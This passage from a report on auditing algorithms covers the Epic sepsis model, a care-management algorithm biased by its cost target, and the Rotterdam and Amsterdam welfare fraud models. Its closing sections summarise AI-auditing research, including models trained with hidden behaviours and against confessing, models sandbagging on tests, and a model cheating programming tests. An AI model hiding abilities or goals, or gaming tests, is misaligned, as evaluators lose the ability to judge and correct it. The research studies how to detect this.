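The algorithm's manufacturer, which had no contact with the researchers until they had finished their analysis, then repeated it on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers also offered other organisations free help with removing bias from their algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, published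 by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the work.

### Knowing the target

Both studies measured a failure that the developers' accuracy figures didn't show, but only Obermeyer and colleagues could confirm the cause straight away. They knew the algorithm's target and had enough data to train comparable models with other targets. Singh could explain why the sepsis model might perform badly, but the 2021 study didn't retrain it with a better definition of sepsis to see whether that helped.

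The algorithm's parameters would have helped them much less. The parameters would show how much each diagnosis or prescription adds to the predicted cost. Those amounts could all be correct, and an auditor still couldn't tell from them that cost is a poor measure of need. An auditor who knew only that the algorithm predicted cost could have suspected the problem without seeing any scores, but would have needed patient records to measure it.

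The sepsis model is less clear-cut. It is a form of logistic regression, a simple formula that weights each input, so its parameters would have shown how much an antibiotic order raised the score. But a list of the inputs would have been enough for an auditor to ask whether doctors order antibiotics before or after the alert.

Skilled testing doesn't help if it uses the wrong criterion. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A bigger sample or full access to the model would only have confirmed that it predicted cost well. Clark expected business understanding, the stage at which an organisation chooses its target, to be "relatively straightforward" to audit, but Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of target perhaps the most important decision in developing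 a prediction algorithm.

### Why the evidence came late

To test a model against outcomes, an auditor needs a record of what happened that doesn't just repeat the model's answer, and enough cases to measure. If a model catches a third of sepsis cases, a sample of 100 cases is enough to estimate that rate to within about 9 percentage points. Michigan's hospitals had about eight cases a day, so they could have collected 100 in two weeks. A model that predicts next year's costs takes at least a year to check, and the invented bank's loans could take longer.

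The sepsis model's failure stayed hidden for years because finding it required adding up results across thousands of patients, not because the data were slow to arrive. Staff had noticed one symptom, an excess of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* says the university paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported too many of them. But nurses and doctors see alerts one patient at a time, as *Augmentation or erosion* points out, and a missed case produces no alert. By the time the 2021 study added up the results, hospitals had been using the model for about three years. Obermeyer and colleagues' study also came years after the care it examined. It was published in 2019 and covered patients from 2013 to 2015.

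Once a model is in use, it can also change the outcomes an auditor compares it with. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. Some definitions of sepsis count those orders as evidence of infection, so the alert can look correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Early treatment could also prevent the sepsis, which would make a correct alert look false.

Hospitals can avoid most of this by running a model silently. The software scores real patients but doesn't show staff the scores, and auditors later compare them with the records. This still requires real patients and time, but no one's care depends on an untested model. A hospital can also run a model on old records before using it, provided the model uses only the information that was available at each moment of a patient's stay.

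### The revised sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its model. It uses a different method, which combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Three studies in 2026 tested it against patient outcomes.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied four health systems that had just begun using the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a silent run of the model in nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, done before deciding whether to use it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used silent scores from three Boston-area hospitals.

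| Study | Hospital visits | Version of the model | Did staff see the alerts? | AUC per visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Tuned to each site | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Trained on local patients | No | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | Standard | No | 0.86 |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. This time, the studies also confirmed Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86. One likely reason is that Epic trained the new version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that all three studies also used.

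The new version also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores calculated after doctors had begun to act, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, which they often do when they suspect sepsis.

False alarms are still a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged in the four health systems had sepsis. The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the counting method. Tuttle and colleagues found six for each correct alarm when they counted each hospital stay once, using its highest score. When they checked the scores hour by hour, as staff would experience them, they found 24, and the AUC was 0.62. Wong and colleagues also checked individual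 predictions and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but with versions tuned to each site.

Results from one hospital don't transfer reliably to another. The score threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude the 30 per cent of sepsis cases that began within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable until then. None of the three studies was designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

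Both tests also fail to count cases of sepsis that no one suspected. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis was never suspected are therefore counted as not having it, and the model's score doesn't fall when it misses them. To find these patients, doctors have to reread a sample of records.

Despite the earlier findings, more than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

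### Checklists and reporting rules for medical AI

Some lessons from the earlier validations have become routine checks in the newer ones. Both Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues repeat Kamran's comparison of scores before and after treatment, and all three 2026 studies report results by sex and race. Wong and colleagues, who call this part of their study a fairness audit, found no group for which the model did unexpectedly badly.

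The studies by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues also follow TRIPOD+AI, which lists what a study of a clinical prediction model should report. STARD-AI does the same for studies of diagnostic tests. Both guidelines help an auditor judge a study, but they don't set a pass mark or require anyone to do a study. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, there was also no agreed quantitative method as of 2024 for routinely checking models in use for bias.

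Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, argues that regulators still accept accuracy measured before launch in place of evidence that patients benefit. Of 950 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024, 60 were later recalled, mostly for diagnostic errors, and 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Mirugwe wants regulators to require tests on new and varied patients before authorisation, with results for each relevant group, and wants developers to involve clinicians from the start. One example of such involvement is TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. In a study at several hospitals, its use was associated with fewer deaths. Mirugwe acknowledges that TREWS and Epic's first model differ in too many ways to attribute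 the difference in results to clinicians' involvement alone.

The care management algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so testing that accuracy wouldn't have exposed its bias, even with separate results for each group. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022), which uses the algorithm as its example, includes a question any generalist can ask about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A hospital could answer yes in good faith, as the algorithm's users presumably would have, so the auditor should also ask for a comparison of the target with a direct measure of health within each group.

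## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, examined at two depths

Clark cited no system that had been audited at both depths, but a model Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud comes close. The city's audit office reviewed it in 2021 and concentrated on how the city managed it. Two years later, journalists published what they found by running the trained model themselves.

### Five hundred small trees

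Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to help choose whose benefits to investigate, alongside random checks and campaigns aimed at particular groups. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city took over in 2018. According to Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that later tested it, the model turned 315 inputs about each person into a risk score between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, money problems and command of Dutch. Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) that 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' own judgements of the person.

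The city ranked everyone by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of the highest scorers each year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could cost people part of their benefit or leave them with a large debt to the city.

Rotterdam trained the model on the records of 12,707 people it had already investigated. It had found that about half of them had broken the rules, and it labeled deliberate fraud and honest mistakes on a form the same way.

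The model is a gradient boosting machine, which is built from decision trees. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about a person, where each answer determines the next question and the last answer leads to a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, and it combined their numbers into the score. Because men and women can get different questions, the same input may raise one person's score and lower another's. Someone with the model file therefore can't look up the effect of being a woman and has to run the model to find it.

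### The audit office's warning

Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021. The review covered the city's use of algorithms, with the welfare model as a case study. Its questions were mostly about management: who was responsible, which choices the city had recorded, and what safeguards it had. It found that the city had no full list of its algorithms, had no one with overall responsibility for them, and didn't evaluate whether they worked better than older methods.

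The audit office couldn't trace how the city had settled ethical questions about the welfare model. Recipients couldn't see what part the algorithm played when the city called them in. *Brief FNV en Platform over Gekleurde Technologie* (2021), a letter to the city council from the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten, says that the case study found no documentation of how the algorithm worked.

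The audit office's most important finding was that proxy variables such as low literacy could lead to biased outcomes, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The office's summary gives no scores or error rates for any group. The letter made the stronger claim that people with low literacy automatically moved up the list.

The audit office also criticised the training data for covering only people the city had investigated, according to *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, an article on the Dutch local government news site gemeente.nu. The article says data on all recipients would have been more correct. But nobody knows whether the people the city never investigated broke the rules, the same gap as with the invented bank's refused applicants. The practical alternative was a random sample, which Rotterdam already had from its random checks.

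The review made six recommendations on responsibility, transparency and fairness, and the city's executive accepted all of them. The consultants Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff (2021), in *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam*, describe the main one as a clear system of governance. They also stress the need for a register of each algorithm's risks and the measures against them. Their plan, finished in July 2021, has staff ask three questions about every algorithm:

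- Is it impossible to explain fully and briefly to an average resident?
- Does the city act on its results without a human assessment first?
- Could it conceivably lead the city to treat someone unjustly?

If the answer to any question is yes or in doubt, the algorithm is classed as high-risk, and the city must assess its effects and enter it in the register. A model with 500 trees that helped pick people for home visits would almost certainly have been classed as high-risk.

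The welfare model itself stayed in use for a while. The union and the civil rights group complained that the city had accepted the advice and carried on as before, and the councillor Richard Moti insisted that year that there was "no bias in both the input and output". Lighthouse dates the suspension to mid-2021, while the article with WIRED puts it late in the year. The city told Lighthouse that it stopped because its own tests had found bias that it couldn't remove. The review came first and probably contributed, but it doesn't deserve all the credit. (The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says that the journalists' 2023 investigation forced the suspension. By then the model had been out of use for more than a year.)

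### How journalists got the model

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the newsroom sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city also sent the list of inputs, its own evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. It released the trained model later, when it faced possible court action.

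Rotterdam refused to hand over the training data because of privacy law and instead sent a web page with charts of each input. The journalists found the individual records behind the charts in the page's source code. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked them to delete the data. The records had no names, phone numbers or postcodes, and Lighthouse decided to keep them until publication. Feathers (2023) remarks in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming, so few auditors without legal powers could repeat the exercise.

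One thing was still missing. The records didn't show which people the city had found breaking the rules.

### The same people, scored twice

The journalists followed the city's practice of counting the top 10 per cent of scores in the training data as high-risk. They tested each of the 315 inputs in two ways. First, they compared groups in the unaltered records, for example the shares of women and of men with a high-risk score. Second, they made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a woman in one and as a man in the other, and scored both. The second test is a paired query like those described earlier, but it uses the records of about 12,700 real people instead of made-up applicants.

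Some inputs can't be changed alone. For example, a person with two children must also be a parent. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the code and data and changed the linked inputs together. A model may behave differently on the records it learned from, so they also repeated the tests on artificial records with similar patterns. The results were mostly similar.

| Group | Real records | Same records with only this changed |
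| --- | --- | --- |
| People who hadn't passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk as those who had | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Parents | 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Women | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher, and 1.25 times as likely to be high-risk |

The two columns measure different things. Parents were heavily over-represented, but parenthood itself explained little of this, so removing that input would have left most of the gap. Being a woman raised the score, but other differences between men and women partly hid the effect.

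Language mattered most among the possible proxies for ethnicity. About 20 inputs measured it in some form. When the journalists set every input for command of Dutch to poor, the model was about 2.2 times as likely to rate someone high-risk as when they set those inputs to good. Age had the largest effect of any single input and could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

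The effects add up. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high-risk as a single Dutch man. For the article with WIRED, the journalists started with a typical 30-year-old man, who ranked 16,815 on a list of 30,000 where everyone above 27,000 risked investigation. Changing him to a woman added 4,542 places, having two children added 2,134, the end of a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. Together, these changes produced a single mother ranked 28,717. The places are approximate because the journalists simulated the list from the average and spread of the city's scores.

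### Fifty-two young people

The training data explained some of this. People under 27 make up 6.93 per cent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative set of 12,707 records would contain about 880 of them, but this one had 52. Even if the city had picked those 52 at random and half had broken the rules, the margin of error on that share would be about 14 percentage points either way. The selection wasn't random, because investigations also began with anonymous tips and with campaigns against particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode. If tips uncovered more violations than other methods and were more often about women, the model would learn to give women higher risk scores whether or not they broke the rules more often.

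Some of the data preparation was crude. The model received a 1 if a caseworker had written anything in a general comment field and a 0 otherwise, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used their notes. Half the people had the code 0 for their language, and the city couldn't say what that code meant.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. Random checks found some violation in about 21 per cent of cases. If the model's selections led to violations 50 per cent more often, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 violations instead of 210, but would still target 685 people who had broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom Lighthouse consulted, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh on this reading, but the gain was small for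 a system with such consequences.

Without the outcomes of past investigations, the journalists couldn't calculate error rates. They showed that the model gave women higher risk scores, but not whether it wrongly flagged them more often. The city had the records needed to check this but declined to share them. The missing outcomes matter less for language, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk based on their language. The tests also covered only the version in use in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, although 70 per cent of the inputs were the same as in the first version.

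### Which review could find what

The table lists the model's faults by lifecycle stage. The third column gives a judgement about what documents and interviews could reveal, and notes where the audit office reported the fault.

| Stage | Fault | Could a document review find it? | What the deeper access added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business understanding | The target treats honest mistakes as fraud | Yes, from the definition | Little |
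| Data understanding | The records cover only people the city had investigated | Yes, and the audit office reported it | The count of 52 young people |
| Data preparation | Good and bad comments become the same number | Only from a detailed description of the inputs | Certainty that the model worked this way |
| Modelling | Language inputs can stand in for ethnicity | Yes, as a risk, and the audit office reported it | The size of the effect |
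| Evaluation | The model is barely better than random checks | Yes, from the city's own evaluation | Nothing, because the journalists used the same evaluation |
| Deployment | Nobody is clearly responsible, and recipients can't see the model's role | Yes, and the audit office reported it | Little |

A generalist could have found most of these faults, or at least reason to suspect them. The journalists had the whole model, but they relied on the city's figures for its accuracy, as a high-level reviewer would have.

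Evaluation also shows that a check can exist in code without ever being used. The city's software included a script to test whether the model picked too many people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it never used the script, though it says it ran similar tests and did find some groups over- or under-represented. An auditor who found the script and recorded it as evidence of bias testing would have wrongly assumed that the city had used it. Asking for the script's latest results would have revealed the mistake within a day.

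### A warning and a measurement

The audit office's warning would have been true whether poor speakers of Dutch were 5 per cent more likely to be rated high-risk or five times as likely, so it was easy to accept in principle even while a councillor denied any bias. The journalists' figure of 2.2 times as likely was harder to dismiss, and Rotterdam acknowledged that their overall findings were valid.

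But the shallower review gave its warning while the city was still using the model, so it was useful to someone near the top of the list in April 2021. The measurement took nearly two years to obtain and came too late for anyone the model had selected.

Measuring the effect also helps with fixing the model. Rotterdam changed its selection of inputs four times and still found bias. The reconstruction suggests this was because removing the obvious proxies left others behind. Besides the 20 or so language inputs, several appointment records also reflected whether someone had passed the language requirement. An auditor who had only the warning would probably have recommended removing the low-literacy input, and might have believed that this solved the problem.

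In 2021 the city could have measured the risk it had just been warned about, because it held the model, the outcomes and a random sample, which is more than the journalists ever got. The most valuable addition to the audit office's review would have been a request that the city do this and publish the result by group.

In May 2024 the audit office published a follow-up, *Kleur bekennen* (roughly, "showing your colours"), at the council's request. It was much milder, according to gemeente.nu. The city had built a governance system by then. *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* (Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues, 2023), the city's own evaluation, had described that system as a foundation that still had to mature. But the audit office found more than 60 algorithms that might be risky, some of them very advanced, while the city's register listed only 20 in September 2024. It called internal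 oversight weak and couldn't tell how officials arrived at their risk estimates.

The Rekenkamer's main objection was that officials were making choices that belonged to politicians. In *Afdoeningsvoorstel toezegging wethouder Struijvenberg over Rapport Rekenkamer Rotterdam kleur bekennen*, the responsible alderman, Struijvenberg (2024), responded with a plan for the council to decide which risks are unacceptable and when the city may use algorithms that develop their own decision rules. The council would start from a national code with thirty values, such as non-discrimination and preventing harm. The city revised its governance again in October 2025. The council's decision matters because neither the 2021 review nor the reconstruction could establish how large a gap between groups is too large. However, an auditor can't determine from the thirty values alone whether a gap of 1.25 times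 is acceptable.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid such faults. The model would screen new welfare applications and flag those that deserved investigation. It used 15 inputs, compared with Rotterdam's 315, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, so staff could see how each input contributed to a score. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

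The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, the city also relied on the framework that the Court of Audit used in its national audit of nine algorithms. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, an issue that no test of the model could settle.

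Before launch, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. As Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains, the city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. By that measure the first model was biased against people without Dutch nationality:

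| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row shows the opposite disparity, since the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant. When groups actually differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the measure in the middle row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

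To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among cases that hadn't deserved investigation. In the tests, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The model seemed about 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

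### The bias changes direction

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications.

| | Tests before launch | Live pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality | Almost no gap after reweighting | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often |
| Gender | Men wrongly flagged 14% more often by the first model | Women wrongly flagged 22% more often |
| Finding cases that deserve investigation | Better than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers |
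| Number of investigations | The city expected fewer | Mostly more |

The threshold was probably too low for real applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse found the reversed bias harder to explain.

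Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would be 18.3 per cent, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. The alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city went back to caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

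The register stated before the pilot that the model could pick out applications better than a member of staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The tests supported this only for a particular set of earlier applications. Nobody had hidden anything, and Lighthouse's own analysis confirmed the pre-launch results. A deeper audit of the same data would probably have given the same reassurance.

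Amsterdam had tested its first model in a trial without consequences for applicants, as hospitals do when they run a sepsis model silently. It skipped a second such trial of the reweighted model on new applications, and instead tried that model on people who could face a real investigation. Its close monitoring limited the harm, because the city found the problem within months, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for about four years.

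### Outcomes without the records

Amsterdam gave Lighthouse the code, the documentation and several versions of the model soon after it asked. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The totals showed how many people in each group the model had flagged correctly and incorrectly, before and after reweighting. With these outcomes, the journalists could measure the error rates they had been unable to measure in Rotterdam, where they had the records but not the outcomes.

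They also found that the first model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, a gap the city hadn't looked for, and that reweighting by nationality widened it.

The arrangement took eight months and depended on the city to report its totals honestly. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered them, and they largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But the city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test records, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse could have looked for the cause if it had had access to the records.

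## Experiments that gave auditors different access to the same models

Rotterdam's audit office and the journalists who came after it differed in skill, time and purpose as well as access, so their results can't show how much access alone contributed. An experiment can keep the model fixed and change only the auditor's access. If the researchers plant the fault themselves, they also know whether the auditor's answer is right. Since December 2025, several groups have run such experiments, often with another AI system as the auditor.

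### AuditBench

For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using documents that describe it for one version and example conversations for another. They then trained one copy of each version not to confess by a milder method and another by a stronger method, which gave 56 models.

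The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models and well behind the best models of late 2026. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and set that model's instructions, and in most runs it had one extra tool. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

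| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which one of the ten guesses was right |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model writing many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model setting up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writing many questions and the first words of the answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
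| Records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques with a helper are all black-box. They made no difference until the helper supplied 20 or 100 prompts at a time. The agent's budget counted only its own text, so the helper gave it many extra queries that did not count against the budget. Some of the 22.5-point gain may come from the number of queries. The techniques also go beyond the ordinary chat that most commercial interfaces offer, so an outside auditor might have to ask the company for them.

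Even with the best tool and ten guesses, the agent missed the behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. In the earlier worked example of the audit risk model, the acceptable detection risk was 12.5 per cent for an auditor who gives one conclusion.

### When a view of the internals helped

Five of the tools were white-box. Two of them, called steering tools, change the model's internal values as it answers. The other three translate those values into a readable form, such as a list of concepts that seem active or a plain-language description.

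The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The honesty tool did 11 points worse than ordinary chat on these models, so the other four must have averaged about 51 per cent. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. After the stronger training against confessing, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

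The best black-box tool reached 86.6 per cent on the models where white-box tools helped most. On the hardest models, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

These averages hide large differences between behaviours. One group of models criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a list of active concepts, which pointed it towards AI policy, and in 14 with plain-language descriptions of the internal values. With either of two helper tools, it succeeded in 15.

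No white-box tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

These results cover only a small part of what an auditor could do with white-box access. The three reading tools gave the agent a fixed report on 50 standard prompts, so it couldn't use them to investigate a suspicion. It also couldn't train the model further. The results show that adding a white-box tool can make an audit worse, but given these limits, they don't refute the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient.

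### Evidence the auditor failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced good evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent reach the right answer. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool without a helper, the agent never used it.

Other tools distracted the agent. The honesty tool often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. When the agent read the records of automated test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often. It became better at spotting a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at spotting one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

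Sometimes the agent had the right clue and misread it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A white-box tool listed concepts related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that white-box tools had mixed effects. An AI agent had a limited number of turns to look for planted biases in clinical language models, and each use of a white-box tool used up two. All three tools helped it find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias.

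### Five models and 240 hours

A stronger auditor might make better use of its tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of the gap to close as agents improve. However, a team of human specialists had a similar problem in a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Another team prepared five language models, two of which scored below their real ability on some tests. This is called sandbagging, and it could lead an auditor to pass a dangerous model as harmless. The specialists, a team of three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

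The auditing team had the models' parameters from the start. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different instructions and use probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal values. It wasn't allowed to train the models until the second phase, when it had another 80 person-hours.

| Model | Truth | Verdict after 160 hours | Verdict after 80 more |
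| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Hiding ability on many tests | Honest (wrong) | Hiding (right) |
| Oak | Hiding ability on one test | Hiding (right) | Honest (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest | Hiding (wrong) | Honest (right) |
| Baobab | Honest | Hiding (wrong) | Hiding (wrong) |
| Yew | Honest | Hiding (wrong) | Hiding (wrong) |

After the first phase, the team was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes had pointed to deception in Cedar on many tests, but they had also given false alarms on other models, and the team didn't trust them enough to overrule what it had seen in the transcripts.

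The team got one answer out of five right, fewer than the two or three expected from tossing a coin. Coin tosses would do that badly 19 per cent of the time, so the game doesn't prove that the team was worse than guessing. It does show that skilled people with the full parameters and four weeks' worth of working hours can confidently reach a wrong conclusion. In an earlier trial with simpler models and 40 person-hours, the team had identified one of the two hiding models and flagged none of the honest ones.

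### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the team trained the audited model repeatedly on a single correct answer from a stronger model, then reran the whole test. If a model has been hiding an ability, one example may be enough to bring it back, whereas a model that lacks the ability should improve less.

This restored Cedar's full performance and exposed it. It would also have exposed Oak, whose score on the relevant test rose by about 35 points when the researchers tried the method after the game. During the game, the team ran out of time to train Oak on that test. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on the relevant test, and became less suspicious. In the second phase, the team gained two correct verdicts but lost one because it took an incomplete deep test as reassurance.

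Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. A model the team knew to be honest also gained 10 points on a reasoning test. The size of a gain could also mislead, because Oak had been underperforming by about 13 points, not 35. With more time, the team would probably have been right about Oak and Yew, but Baobab would have been hard to clear.

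How much these false alarms matter depends on what the auditor has to establish. To find out how capable a model is, the auditor can train it on an example and use the new score, without deciding whether the model had been hiding anything. A higher score isn't enough to establish whether the model or its developer misled the evaluators. For this purpose, permission to train a copy was more useful than permission to inspect it. However, the training method needs a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

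The game involved only one auditing team and ten models, counting the trial, so Taylor and colleagues give no detection rates. Its rules rewarded strong accusations, which may have inflated the team's stated confidence. The researchers trained the models directly to underperform. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal what it was doing, or harder to catch, because it could adapt to the auditor's methods.

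### The same queries, with and without the internals

A fairer test of white-box access gives every auditor the same queries. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Every auditor, again an AI system, saw the same ten decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 new cases. Some also got the output of one white-box tool.

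Some of the models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described the wrong rule. When the explanations were true, an auditor who asked for them did at least as well as one with any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based tools, which show how strongly each input affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

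Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any such tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* ÷ 2)

Here *I* is the information, in units called nats, that the tool adds about the model's next decision once the auditor has the queries and the explanation. If *I* is 0.02, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the queries already determine the answer, *I* is zero and a view of the internals can't help. The formula gives only the maximum gain, and an auditor who misreads the tool's output will gain less.

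White-box access added even less in *Computation, not weight access* (2026). Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger auditor, to examine small networks that predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage in simulated patients. The auditor could run code either on the network's parameters or only on its predictions. On networks with 3,457 and 38,401 parameters, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs with access to the parameters and all 12 without.

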